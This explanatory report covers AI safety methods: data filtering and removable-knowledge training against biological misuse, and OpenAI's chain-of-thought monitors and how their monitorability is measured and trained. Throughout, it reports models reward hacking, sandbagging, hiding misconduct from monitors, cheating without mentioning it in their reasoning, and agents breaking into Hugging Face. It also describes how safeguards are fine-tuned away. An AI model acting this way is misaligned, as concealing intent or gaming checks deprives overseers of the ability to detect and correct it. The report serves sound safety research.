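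The need for technical skill is a weaker barrier than it was. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, GovAI, an AI policy research group, argues that filtering slows or deters attackers rather than blocking them, and that language models can help people remove safeguards from open biology models. In *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026), AISI describes a test of whether agents can recreate such tools from limited public information, and expects them to get better at it. Fine-tuning a model whose weights and code are already available should be easier than recreating one. Maiwald and colleagues withheld their weights and fine-tuning code for fear of misuse.

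They think controlling access to data is more promising. Their models learned little about a virus family from the other families, so an attacker who wants a model to be good at one family probably needs sequences from it. Restricting new data on the most dangerous viruses could therefore make a filter harder to undo, though it would do nothing about sequences that are already public.

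## Selective gradient masking: storing risky knowledge in removable parts

When developers filter dangerous documents out of the training data, the whole model learns from any they miss, and every user loses something if they remove a useful one. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that leaves the risky text in the data. The developer controls which weights learn from that text and deletes those weights after training. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) presented a version called selective gradient masking and tested how well it works when some of the text is mislabelled.

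### Three kinds of text

Each layer of a language model contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier words, and neurons, the units that process the result. Before training, Shilov and colleagues reserve a small share of each for the risky subject. In their largest model, they reserved one of 32 heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in every layer. A classifier then sorts the training text into three groups.

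| Group | Which text | What the model predicts with | Which weights change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget | The classifier is confident that it belongs to the risky subject | The whole network | Only the reserved weights |
| Retain | The classifier is confident that it does not | Everything except the reserved weights | Only the other weights |
| Unlabelled | All remaining text | The whole network | All weights |

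On forget text, training calculates a gradient for every weight, then masks the gradients of the unreserved weights by setting them to zero before the update. On retain text, training temporarily sets the reserved weights themselves to zero, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero.

The 2024 method blocked gradients at the activations instead of the weights. This changed the updates that other weights received and let some unreserved weights learn from the risky text. When Shilov and colleagues tried it on Wikipedia, the fully trained model was roughly where a filtered model had been 20% of the way through training.

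### Spanish stories that the classifier missed

Shilov and colleagues first tried to remove Spanish from a small bilingual model, because they knew the correct label for every document. They had a language model translate a collection of simple English children's stories into Spanish, and trained a model with 64 million weights on both versions. They moved some of the Spanish stories into the unlabelled group, as if a classifier had missed them.

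When even a few Spanish stories were missed, the model's error on Spanish dropped quickly under filtering but much more slowly under masking. With 1% of the Spanish stories missed, the masked model ended up almost as bad at Spanish as a model that had never seen any. Its English was slightly worse, about as good as the filtered model's had been 80% of the way through training.

To measure how much Spanish leaked into the unreserved weights, Shilov and colleagues trained ordinary models on the English stories plus varying amounts of Spanish. When the classifier missed about 144 million tokens of Spanish, 20% of the total, the masked model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 tokens of it, a leakage of about 0.7%. Filtering has a leakage of 100% by definition, since the model learns normally from whatever the filter misses.

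This seems to happen because the reserved weights absorb what the model learns from missed examples. Suppose the model's score for the right Spanish word is the sum of a contribution from the reserved weights and one from the rest, and training pushes the total towards 10. If labelled stories have already raised the reserved contribution to 9, training on missed stories only needs to add 1. Even if half of that goes to the other weights, they contribute only 0.5. A filtered model has no reserved weights, so the same missed stories can raise the contribution of its ordinary weights to 10.

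Shilov and colleagues found some direct evidence for this. When they fed Spanish text to a trained model without masking, the gradients were larger, relative to the size of the weights, in the reserved part than in the rest. However, the unreserved weights received updates of similar size from Spanish and English, so update size can't fully explain why so little Spanish leaked, and the direction of the updates may matter too.

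Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights, which is encouraging, but even the largest model is tiny. Spanish is also easy to separate because it shares few words with English. Masking has an advantage over filtering only if the classifier makes mistakes. When the classifier catches every Spanish story, filtering works just as well and takes less compute.

### Biology in Wikipedia

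In the second experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, using topic labels from Wikipedia's own classifier. Biology articles, which made up 3.7% of the text, were the forget set. The labels apply to whole articles, so a medical article full of biology still counts as medicine. The researchers compared masking with two data filters. The weak filter removed only the biology articles, while the strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment.

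They converted each model's prediction error into a compute penalty. A 38% penalty means an ordinary model could reach the same error with 38% less compute than its full training run.

| Method | Biology | Related subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

Masking removed the most biology knowledge and preserved more knowledge of related subjects than the strict filter did. At any given level of general knowledge during training, the masked model was also worse at biology than either filtered model. But masking slowed the learning of everything else, by 5% according to one part of Shilov and colleagues' paper and 6% according to another. The filtered models gained general knowledge because they used the same amount of computation on a smaller range of subjects.

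The penalty on related subjects is harder to interpret. The weak filter discarded every biology article and lost only 7% on those subjects, so masking did more damage than leaving the articles out. Some of the extra damage is probably intended, because the reserved weights also absorb biology from medical articles. Prediction error can't show how much useful medical knowledge was removed too.

Shilov and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on an equal mixture of biology and other articles until it predicted biology as well as an unfiltered model. The model treated with RMU to remove biology knowledge needed 13 million biology tokens. The weakly filtered model needed 85 million, and the strictly filtered and masked models each needed 92 million. Masking therefore resists relearning about as well as filtering does.

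For comparison, the original training data contained about 137 million biology tokens, so the attacker has to teach the model a large part of the subject again. This is still cheap because the model is small. The attack would take about 15 minutes on one H100 and cost around a dollar, by the conversion that Maiwald and colleagues used for protein models.

A model that is slightly worse at everything might relearn more slowly for that reason alone. To check this, Shilov and colleagues repeated the attack on filtered models whose training they had stopped early, when their general knowledge matched the masked model's. The masked model took about as long to recover as the weakly filtered one. It regained biology knowledge faster at first, which suggests that masking had hidden some of that knowledge only superficially.

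### The objection from memorization sinks

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, had already tried to force knowledge into reserved neurons to stop models from reciting particular documents, and had run into two problems. They repeated 100 children's stories 128 times each among 20,000 other stories. The repeated stories could change only the reserved neurons, and the other stories could change only the remaining neurons.

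The resulting model was much worse at predicting new stories than an ordinary one, even with all its neurons in place. The general neurons had learned nothing from the repeated stories, which contained useful English as well as text to memorise. Removing the reserved neurons made the model even worse, and did more damage the longer the model had trained. Ghosal and colleagues call this co-adaptation. The reserved neurons contribute to the model's predictions while the other neurons are learning, so the others come to depend on them. They prove that in a simple two-layer network, deleting the reserved neuron does not give the same model as training without the document.

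Selective gradient masking partly solves the second problem, co-adaptation, which requires the reserved neurons to be active while the others learn. Masking switches the reserved neurons off for retain text. In the Wikipedia experiment, only 10% of the non-biology text was classed as retain text, but this was apparently enough to keep the loss of general knowledge small.

Masking slowed general learning and made the complete model bad at biology even before Shilov and colleagues deleted anything. The model's compute penalty on biology was 85%, so it would have been little use to a biologist. When they reserved more neurons and let biology text update some of the shared weights, the penalty before deletion fell to 30%. The penalty after deletion was 88%, compared with 99% under full masking, so the reduced model kept somewhat more knowledge of biology.

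Ghosal and colleagues proposed an alternative called memorization sinks. Shared neurons learn from every document, and each document also switches on its own small selection of extra neurons, the sinks. Other documents rarely use the same selection, so details specific to one document survive there, while patterns common to many documents build up in the shared neurons. Shilov and colleagues tested a similar design on biology. It preserved more general knowledge than full masking, but its trade-off between forgetting biology and keeping general knowledge was worse than that of masking or either filter.

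The two methods suit different purposes. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) trained a model with a billion weights on about six million Wikipedia articles and gave each article its own selection of sinks. Switching off an article's sinks removed facts that appeared only there and kept facts that other articles shared, much as retraining without the article would have done. A publisher with a copyright claim needs this kind of removal. But a dangerous fact that appears in several papers would stay in the shared neurons unless the developer gave all the papers on the subject the same sinks.

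### A module for each subject

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) extended gradient routing to several subjects at once and to models with up to 5 billion weights. Its method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), adds a small group of neurons to every layer for each risky subject. When the model trains on virology text, the virology module is active and learns from all of it, while the core (the rest of the network) learns from only some of it. On ordinary text, training sometimes switches on a random module so that the core learns to work both with and without modules.

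The share of risky text that reaches the core is adjustable, so Roland and colleagues could measure the first problem that Ghosal and colleagues described. They use a compute ratio, where 1 means the model performs as well as a fully trained ordinary model and 0.6 means it performs as well as that model did 60% of the way through training. They tested this on children's stories, with topics such as alien encounters standing in for risky subjects. As they raised the share from none to all, the ratio rose from 0.90 to 0.97 on ordinary stories and from 0.88 to 1.04 on topics whose module was switched on, but it also rose from 0.69 to 0.89 on topics whose module was switched off. Complete isolation does harm learning, but sharing more makes removal less effective.

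The experiments also reproduced something like co-adaptation. When a module was active for all the ordinary text, the ratio on ordinary stories dropped to 0.79 once the modules were switched off. When a module was active about half the time, the model did equally well with the modules on or off, at about 0.93.

The main experiments covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for a company's private code. Together these subjects made up 1% of the training text. At 800 million weights, one modular model performed about as well as five models with different subjects filtered out, using a fifth of the training compute. It was also about as resistant as the filtered models to fine-tuning aimed at restoring the missing knowledge. That fine-tuning used only about half a million tokens per subject, though, and Roland and colleagues expect a better-equipped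 attacker to recover some of the knowledge.

Training a model only on harmless text and then using LoRA to add each risky subject separately is simpler than GRAM and did nearly as well. But GRAM's modules worked together when several were on at once, whereas the LoRA additions interfered with one another. GRAM also worked better when labels were missing. When half of the training text had no label, filtering and LoRA both left a ratio of 0.85 on the risky subjects, compared with 0.60 for GRAM. These ratios can overstate how much risky knowledge remains, because in small models much of what helps to predict a virology paper is ordinary language.

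As models grew from 50 million to 5 billion weights, the ratio on removed subjects fell, and GRAM stayed close to filtering at every size. This fits the pattern in protein models, where filtering also took away more from larger models. Larger models also seemed to resist fine-tuning better, but the attacker always had half a million tokens, which was a shrinking share of the training data as models grew. The results at 2 billion and 5 billion weights come from only one training run per method.

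### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

All these methods require training from scratch. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to move knowledge that a trained model already contains. Their method, REX, works on mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks called experts and a router picks a few of them for each token.

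Jin and colleagues first count how often the router picks each expert on hazardous text and on ordinary text. In every layer, they copy the eight experts most strongly associated with hazardous text and weaken the originals. They then train the model further, so that hazardous text changes only the copies and ordinary text changes only the original experts, while the copies are switched off. During this training, the router learns to send hazardous text to the copies. They then remove the copies and apply a light round of RMU to the remaining model.

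The table shows the percentage of correct answers on WMDP's biology questions for three open-weight models. The fine-tuning in the last three rows used 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction-following examples, with no life-science material.

| Version | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2 | 83.4 | 78.9 |
| Copies removed, no RMU | 62.9 | 64.3 | 70.2 |
| Copies removed, then RMU | 32.4 | 29.6 | 33.6 |
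| Fine-tuned with the copies attached, then copies removed | 42.8 | 55.0 | 41.3 |
| Fine-tuned after the copies were gone | 63.0 | 64.6 | 55.7 |
| RMU on the original, then fine-tuned | 78.8 | 81.0 | 71.5 |

Removing the copies lowered the scores by only 9 to 20 points, and RMU caused most of the remaining drop, so much of the knowledge had stayed in the original weights. The copies also hold a working version of it, since reattaching them to the cleaned Qwen3.5 raised its score from 32.4% to 80.8%.

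Jin and colleagues emphasise the rise from 32.4% to 42.8% on Qwen3.5, which is small compared with the rise in other unlearned models. But that result depends on fine-tuning with the copies attached, so that they absorb any hazardous knowledge that returns, and then removing them. Only the developer can do this, because someone who downloads the reduced model doesn't have the copies. Their ordinary fine-tuning would bring the score back to about 63%. That is still better than RMU alone, but the knowledge is far from removed, and a deliberate attacker would train on biology papers instead of harmless examples.

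### Choosing who gets the full model

With removable parts, a developer can use one training run to produce a complete model for vetted users and a reduced model for everyone else, whereas filtering requires a separate run for each version. Li and colleagues suggested a similar arrangement for RMU, but masking makes the removed knowledge harder to restore. GRAM allows finer distinctions, since four modules can be turned on or off in 16 combinations. For example, a virology laboratory could have the virology module without the cybersecurity module.

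A developer who filters training data must decide before training what knowledge to withhold from everyone who uses the model. If the knowledge is stored in removable parts, the developer can decide after training, and separately for each customer. The limit on what the model knows then depends partly on who is allowed to use that knowledge, so it is only as reliable as the developer's checks on its customers.

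Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, explains why those checks need information from outside the conversation. An attacker can split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions, such as which features of a virus's surface human antibodies recognise. A student might ask the same thing, and anyone can claim to be a researcher. Wybitul proposes no verification for most requests, but a confirmed link to an institution for advanced bioengineering, chemical synthesis and cybersecurity. Wybitul also makes an untested proposal in which the model would switch on a virology module when an answer required it, and the system would then check the user's credentials before the answer continued. Wybitul leaves open how to set verification levels and where to draw the boundaries between subjects, and accepts that the checks raise problems of privacy and unequal access.

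The complete model also has to be worth using. Under the strictest masking it was not, because of the 85% penalty on biology. REX did better. After fine-tuning, its complete models scored 2 to 6 points below the originals on hazardous biology and cybersecurity.

How well selective gradient masking protects against someone who holds the weights depends on which version they have. If a developer deletes the modules before publishing a model, anyone who downloads it faces roughly the same task in recovering the risky knowledge as with a model trained on filtered data. But a thief who copies the complete model from the company's servers gets the modules too. A company that trained only on filtered data would have no such version to steal.

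These methods are still experimental. Anthropic, which collaborated on GRAM, has not applied it to any Claude model or tested it at the scale of leading models. Roland and colleagues measured only how well their models predict text, and they do not know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

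## OpenAI's reasoning monitors: reading and penalising written thoughts

A reasoning monitor, usually another language model, reads an agent's chain of thought and flags signs of misconduct. Unlike filtering, unlearning and masking, which all try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, it removes nothing from the model.

### How one model reads another

A coding agent asked to make a program pass its tests might write some reasoning, edit a file, run the tests and write more reasoning. A monitor reads this text alongside the agent's actions and judges whether anything looks suspicious. If the agent has written that it plans to tamper with the tests, the surrounding software can block the next action, replace it with a safer one or send the case for closer review. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) report in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that misbehaving models often reveal their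 intentions in phrases such as "Let's hack". Early monitors were ordinary language models, less capable than the agents they watched, with written instructions and no special training. Even a monitor that raises many false alarms can be useful if the response causes little disruption, such as making the agent try the step again.

The first large test came from OpenAI in March 2025. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Bowen Baker and colleagues looked for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. The monitor was substantially better at catching misconduct when it could read the model's reasoning than when it saw only the actions, since a strange edit to a file can look like an honest mistake without the reasoning behind it. In the abstract of a 2025 talk, *The Importance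 and Fragility of CoT Monitorability*, Baker calls the technique highly effective during both training and deployment but warns that it may not last.

OpenAI also monitors the agents its own staff use. By March 2026, it had used one monitoring system for five months on tens of millions of coding sessions, according to the trade publication IT Brief Australia. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them because staff were deliberately testing the system. No real conversation triggered an alert of the highest severity. The monitor flagged every case that employees had reported, and found others. This is weak evidence about how much it missed, because both staff and the monitor could have overlooked the same misconduct. The monitor also checked sessions after the agent had acted, so it could detect harm but not prevent it.

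The later system in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) has four automated layers, in this order: probes on the model's activations, a model that reviews cases, an agent that investigates them, and a further automated investigation. People then respond to the findings.

### Reading a thought and penalising it

Reasoning models learn largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader usually scores only the result, so training puts little pressure on the chain of thought to look good, and it may reveal intentions that would lower the model's score if they appeared in the answer.

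A monitor that only reads a model's reasoning does not restrict what the model thinks. A developer could also penalise the model in training whenever the monitor finds a bad intention, which would teach it not to have certain thoughts, or at least not to write them down. Baker and colleagues also tried this, and found that the model can stop writing down its bad intentions but still misbehave. The developer is then worse off than before, because the monitor no longer reveals the misconduct.

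People often confuse reading a model's reasoning with penalising it because the same monitor can do both, and some practices fall in between. Suppose a developer uses a monitor to find training tasks with exploitable grading, repairs them and trains a new model. No model is penalised for its reasoning, but the developer repairs only the flaws that the reasoning revealed, so over many rounds training may favour models whose reasoning reveals less. Korbak and colleagues call this evolutionary pressure. Training on answers alone can also affect the reasoning, since the same weights produce both. Showing the reasoning to users is also risky, because a company might then feel pressure to make it look respectable.

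Guan, Wang and colleagues write in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026) that OpenAI therefore tries to avoid strong direct pressure on the chain of thought. Korbak and colleagues think a developer might still reasonably supervise the reasoning if doing so made a model much better behaved and only slightly harder to monitor.

### Why a model would write its plans down

Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, give two reasons to expect useful evidence in a chain of thought. One is that models need to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks. Inside a language model, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so the last layer's result can reach the first layer only if the model writes a token and reads it back. If a model has 60 layers and a plan takes 300 layers of calculation, with each step depending on the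 one before, the calculation has to pass through written text at least four times.

This sets only a minimum, and four tokens would give a monitor very little information. It also doesn't guarantee that the text means what it appears to mean. Korbak and colleagues base that assumption on the observation that models learn from human writing and by default use words much as people do. They think the most severe harms, such as a sophisticated cyberattack or a model copying its own weights out of a company unnoticed, will probably require long planning of this kind.

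The other reason is that models tend to write out their reasoning even when a task doesn't require it, so a monitor can also catch some misconduct on easy tasks. This is less dependable, because a model with information about the monitor might stop writing its reasoning out.

Even on a hard task, a model could write down the harmless part of its reasoning and do the incriminating part in its activations. An agent with access to important systems might also cause serious damage in one step that needs no planning. Some researchers are designing models that pass information through their layers repeatedly without writing anything, which would undermine the argument that models need to write out their reasoning on hard tasks. Korbak and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring only as an addition to other safeguards.

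### Reasoning that leaves things out

A chain of thought is faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the answer. Researchers often test this with hints. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), testers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a note that a Stanford professor favours a different, randomly chosen option. If the model switches to that option, they check whether its reasoning accounts for the change.

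Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, showed that a model's written reasoning may not reveal what influenced its answer. *Thought Branches* (2025) cites their work as evidence that a hint can shift a model's answers even when the reasoning never mentions it. *Thought Branches* also points out that a hint might lead the model into an obviously bad argument, which a monitor could notice, or slightly bias each step, which would be much harder to see. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint, though it tested only small models, with three to eight billion weights.

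Monitorability, which Guan and colleagues define as whether a monitor can predict some property of an agent's behaviour from its reasoning, is a different requirement from faithfulness. Their example is an agent that does long multiplication and leaves out the step 2 × 2 = 4. Its reasoning is not completely faithful, but a monitor with the same knowledge can still follow it. Conversely, *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier research in which models appeared faithful but were hard to monitor because they omitted key factors.

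The omissions that Chen and colleagues found matter to a monitor when they conceal something harmful. Leaving out a quiz hint does no damage, but an agent that doesn't mention why it is changing a payment could defeat the monitor. Korbak and colleagues add that most faithfulness tests use simple questions and don't separate what a model needs to write from what it tends to write. These tests therefore reveal little about long, difficult tasks, where the case for monitoring is strongest.

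### Measuring monitorability

OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025) turned this definition into a set of tests, most of which Guan and colleagues have since released. Their score, g-mean², multiplies the share of misconduct that a monitor catches by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% of misconduct and clears 90% of innocent cases scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero because it clears no innocent cases.

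In one of the tests, a model may sandbag, or do badly on purpose. In the 2025 study, the monitor's score on this test dropped late in a reinforcement-learning run. Guan and colleagues later traced the drop to noise rather than to the model learning to hide its sandbagging. They run each problem 30 times with a prompt meant to induce the behaviour and 30 times without it. If the prompt has no effect, the behaviour still looks more common with it about half the time by chance, and the monitor then loses points for missing sandbagging that didn't happen.

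They now use 60% of the runs to find problems with a real effect, and calculate the score from the other 40%. After about 600 training steps, fewer than 10% of the problems qualified, too few to report a score. This removes the evidence of a decline, but it doesn't show that the model stayed monitorable, because the model was hardly sandbagging any more, which left little for the test to measure.

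Later research is less reassuring about training and scale. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can make models better at controlling what their reasoning contains, and that models that predict text better can do more reasoning without writing it down. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finds that several properties that make monitoring possible are already weakening.

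Google DeepMind has a measure that is easier to run and needs no examples of misconduct. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had a language model grade reasoning from 0 to 4 on legibility (whether the user could follow the text) and coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer). They graded reasoning only for correct answers to hard questions, since a model can answer an easy question first and make up an explanation afterwards. When they deliberately garbled good reasoning, its legibility score fell to half the maximum or less.

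Five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, scored 97% to 100% of the maximum for legibility and 95% to 99% for coverage. The models were solving science and mathematics problems and had no incentive to hide their reasoning. Emmons and colleagues present the measure as an early warning of declining monitorability, and say developers still need separate tests with models that try to evade a monitor.

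### Rewarding informative reasoning

If penalties for bad thoughts backfire, a developer might instead reward reasoning that makes the model's behaviour easier to predict. Earlier researchers tried rewarding models when a monitor judged them correctly, but the gains were limited and inconsistent. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, left the monitor out of training. They reward a chain of thought for how much it helps to predict the output that follows:

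r = (1 ÷ |o|) × [log p(o given x, z) − log(average over k of p(o given x, zₖ))]

Here x is the prompt, z is the chain of thought, o is the output that followed it, and |o| is the output's length in tokens. The model responds to the same prompt several times, and the zₖ are the resulting chains of thought, including z. The model assigns the probabilities. The part in square brackets, averaged over many outputs, estimates the mutual information between the chain of thought and the output, given the prompt.

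Suppose the model answers a question four times. Its first answer, a single token, has a probability of 0.8 given the chain of thought that led to it, and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 given the other three chains of thought. The average is 0.3, so the reward is ln(0.8 ÷ 0.3), or about 0.98. If all four chains of thought had consisted of empty phrases that suited any answer, the probabilities would have been equal and the reward zero.

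Anwar and colleagues give the most informative quarter of the chains of thought no extra credit over the rest, so training focuses on the less informative ones. They also limit how far the outputs that follow a given chain of thought can differ from the original model's. Without this limit, the model could earn more reward by giving ordinary words private meanings.

The researchers tried the method on three models whose reasoning had become less informative. The first was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, which they had trained to reason more briefly. Its combined score for legibility and coverage on hard science questions had fallen from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The method recovered 56% of this loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24%.

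The other two models had learned to conceal misconduct. One, which wrote code that passed the tests it could see but failed others, had learned concealment under pressure from a monitor. The other, a customer-support model that denied product defects, had learned it from documents that described a monitor, without any penalty on its reasoning. The last row is the first row multiplied by the share of misconduct that the monitor missed.

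| Measure, before and after training | Coding model | Customer-support model |
|---|---|---|
| How often the model misbehaved | 86.3% → 26.6% | 55.6% → 24.5% |
| Share of misconduct the monitor caught | 1.4% → 37.4% | 39.5% → 93.1% |
| How often misconduct went unnoticed | about 85% → 17% | about 34% → 2% |

The monitor still missed most of the remaining cheating in the coding test. False alarms stayed rare, rising from 2.9% to 3.9%. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the gain. Anwar and colleagues trained another version only to write more, to about the same length, and the monitor caught just 3.9% of its cheating.

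The method also helped when nobody had damaged the model's reasoning. Anwar and colleagues gave a monitor part of a model's reasoning about a harmful request and had it predict whether the response would be safe. On one set of requests, the monitor's accuracy rose from 64% to 75%, where guessing scores 50%. On two other sets, it rose by about five points.

### Does this avoid the danger of penalising thoughts?

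Bakker and Anwar (2026) write in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, an informal summary of the paper, that the method avoids training against the monitor. That seems right in a narrow sense, because nobody labels any thought as bad and training never shows the model a particular monitor to satisfy. A plan to cheat earns as much reward as an honest plan that predicts the output equally well, but a model that leaves its plan out of the reasoning tends to lose reward.

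The method still puts direct pressure on the chain of thought, and the reward measures what the model can predict from the text, not what a person can understand. The limit on changed meanings uses the original model as its reference, so if that model already gave some words private meanings, the limit would tend to preserve them.

The training changes the model's behaviour as well as making it visible. Anwar and colleagues distinguish revelation, in which the model does the same thing but explains it more openly, from replacement, in which it switches to different reasoning and behaviour. The coding model improved mainly through replacement, by writing more of the reasoning that already led it to correct code. But nothing in the reward favours good behaviour, so a developer could not count on the same improvement elsewhere.

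No training objective can guarantee that a model won't learn to look open while remaining able to hide its reasoning. Anwar and colleagues checked for this on the science questions and found no meaningful increase in the model's control over its reasoning after adjusting for length. They do not yet know whether the gains would persist after further training or under a determined attempt to evade the monitor. The method avoids the incentive that made penalties backfire, but a developer would still need to test the trained model against monitors and evasion attempts that were not used in developing it.

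### Which sources of harm a monitor addresses

Reasoning monitors are most useful against a model that pursues a goal nobody gave it, because each action may look innocent on its own and the written reasoning may be the only outward sign of that goal. They can also help with prompt injection. Korbak and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to", which shows that the order did not come from the user. When a user asks a company's service for harmful help, the reasoning may show that the model recognised the request's purpose, though a filter on the answer might catch the same case.

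Monitors are less effective against operator error. In Shah and colleagues' power-grid example, the agent's reasoning would look sensible, and a monitor with the same information would have no reason to flag it.

All of this depends on the monitor running wherever the agents do, and it wasn't when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) want independent evaluators to check that a developer's monitors cover every internal use, can detect an agent operating outside the developer's control, and are themselves trustworthy. The last check matters because developers often build monitors from their own models, which might share the agent's faults.

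Like other controls outside the model, a monitor gives no protection once someone else runs the weights, and that person has no reason to build one that blocks their own requests. Training for monitorability changes the weights, so a downloaded model might still explain its plans clearly. But only the person misusing the model would read those explanations, and they could fine-tune it to stop giving them.

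## GPT-6 Astra: when less of the reasoning is written down

A reasoning monitor can read only what a model writes. In early September 2026, just before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the technology publication The Information reported that the company had built the model with a technique that lets it do more of its reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI disputed the report, but in its own tests, Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects monitoring to keep getting harder.

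### Looped layers

Researchers call the technique recurrent depth, or a looped transformer. In an ordinary language model, each token passes through every layer once. Kahn (2026) explains in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model…* that a looped model feeds the output of a block of layers back into the same block several times, without producing any text between passes.

A model with 60 layers has to write at least four tokens to carry out a plan that takes 300 layers of calculation in sequence. If a block of 20 of those layers runs four times instead of once, the model has an effective depth of 120 layers, and two written tokens are enough. If the block runs 13 times, the depth reaches 300 and the model can finish the plan without writing anything.

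Developers have commercial reasons to want less of the reasoning written down. Kahn cites studies in which looped models matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Hidden reasoning also makes it harder for a rival to copy a model by training on its outputs.

### The objections and OpenAI's reply

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing "one of the few redlines" in the industry. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, told Kahn that reading chains of thought had been one of the only ways to reconstruct what OpenAI's agents did in the Hugging Face break-in. Ryan Greenblatt, who took part in that investigation, made the same point in a post quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the release. He was most concerned that developers would scale up the technique until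 a model reasoned almost entirely in its activations.

Pachocki replied within hours that the depth of computation in OpenAI's leading models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Depth here means the longest chain of calculations, each depending on the one before, that a model can do between one token and the next. Pachocki agreed that monitoring was getting weaker, but said the reasons did not depend on architecture, and wanted to prevent confused reporting from causing "a race into unmonitorability". Mills (2026) reports in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that OpenAI also said Astra's shorter written reasoning was not intentional.

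Some critics welcomed the clarification that the increase in depth was small, including Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, who had called the news very bad if true. If the factor of two is right, Astra is more like the 120-layer example than the 300-layer one, and it still has to write out long calculations. The worry about precedent remains, however. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, replied that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not, and he urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

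Pachocki had already endorsed something similar as a co-author of the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues, which asked developers to measure and report how well others can monitor their models. Constantin (2026) notes this in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* and adds that the European Union's code of practice turns the request into a filing to the EU's AI Office.

### Solving problems without written working

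Testers can measure unwritten reasoning by making a model answer immediately, with no chain of thought, and recording how hard a problem it can solve. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses competition mathematics and estimates how long a strong student would need for each problem. A model's time horizon is the student time at which it gets half the problems right. If a model solves 90% of the two-minute problems, 50% of the ten-minute ones and 5% of the one-hour ones, its time horizon is ten minutes.

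OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, gives AISI's first estimates as 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In December, AISI's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that monitorability was in some respects weakening "faster than we anticipated". It estimated about 40 minutes for Astra and no more than about 6 for any earlier model tested, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the report. Astra's figure had risen since September, but the figure for earlier models had risen proportionally more, so Astra's lead fell from more than eightfold to about sevenfold.

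In September, AISI warned that contamination might have inflated its estimate. If some of the problems were in Astra's training data, it could recall the answers instead of working them out. Outside researchers cannot easily check this because OpenAI does not offer the public a version of Astra with its reasoning switched off.

The horizon also measures a rather different ability from planning harm unseen. A competition problem is self-contained and has a short answer, whereas an attack on a computer network takes many steps that depend on how the network responds, so Astra probably could not plan 40 minutes' worth of sabotage without writing anything. But smaller misdeeds need much less planning. In separate tests, AISI found that every model it examined for cheating tried to cheat, often without reasoning about it in its chain of thought.

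### Controlling what the reasoning contains

A model that writes out its reasoning could still choose what to put in it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, published in March 2026, introduced a test of this ability called CoT-Control. Each of its more than 13,000 tasks combines a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the chain of thought, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. The score is the share of chains of thought that follow the instruction.

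The 13 models in the study scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. They often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, but kept breaking it. Larger models did somewhat better, but all became less able to comply the longer they reasoned. Reinforcement learning on mathematics cut the score of one small open model, OLMo-3-7B, by more than a factor of ten. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores only slightly. OpenAI concluded that this kind of control was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at the time, and proposed the test as an early warning.

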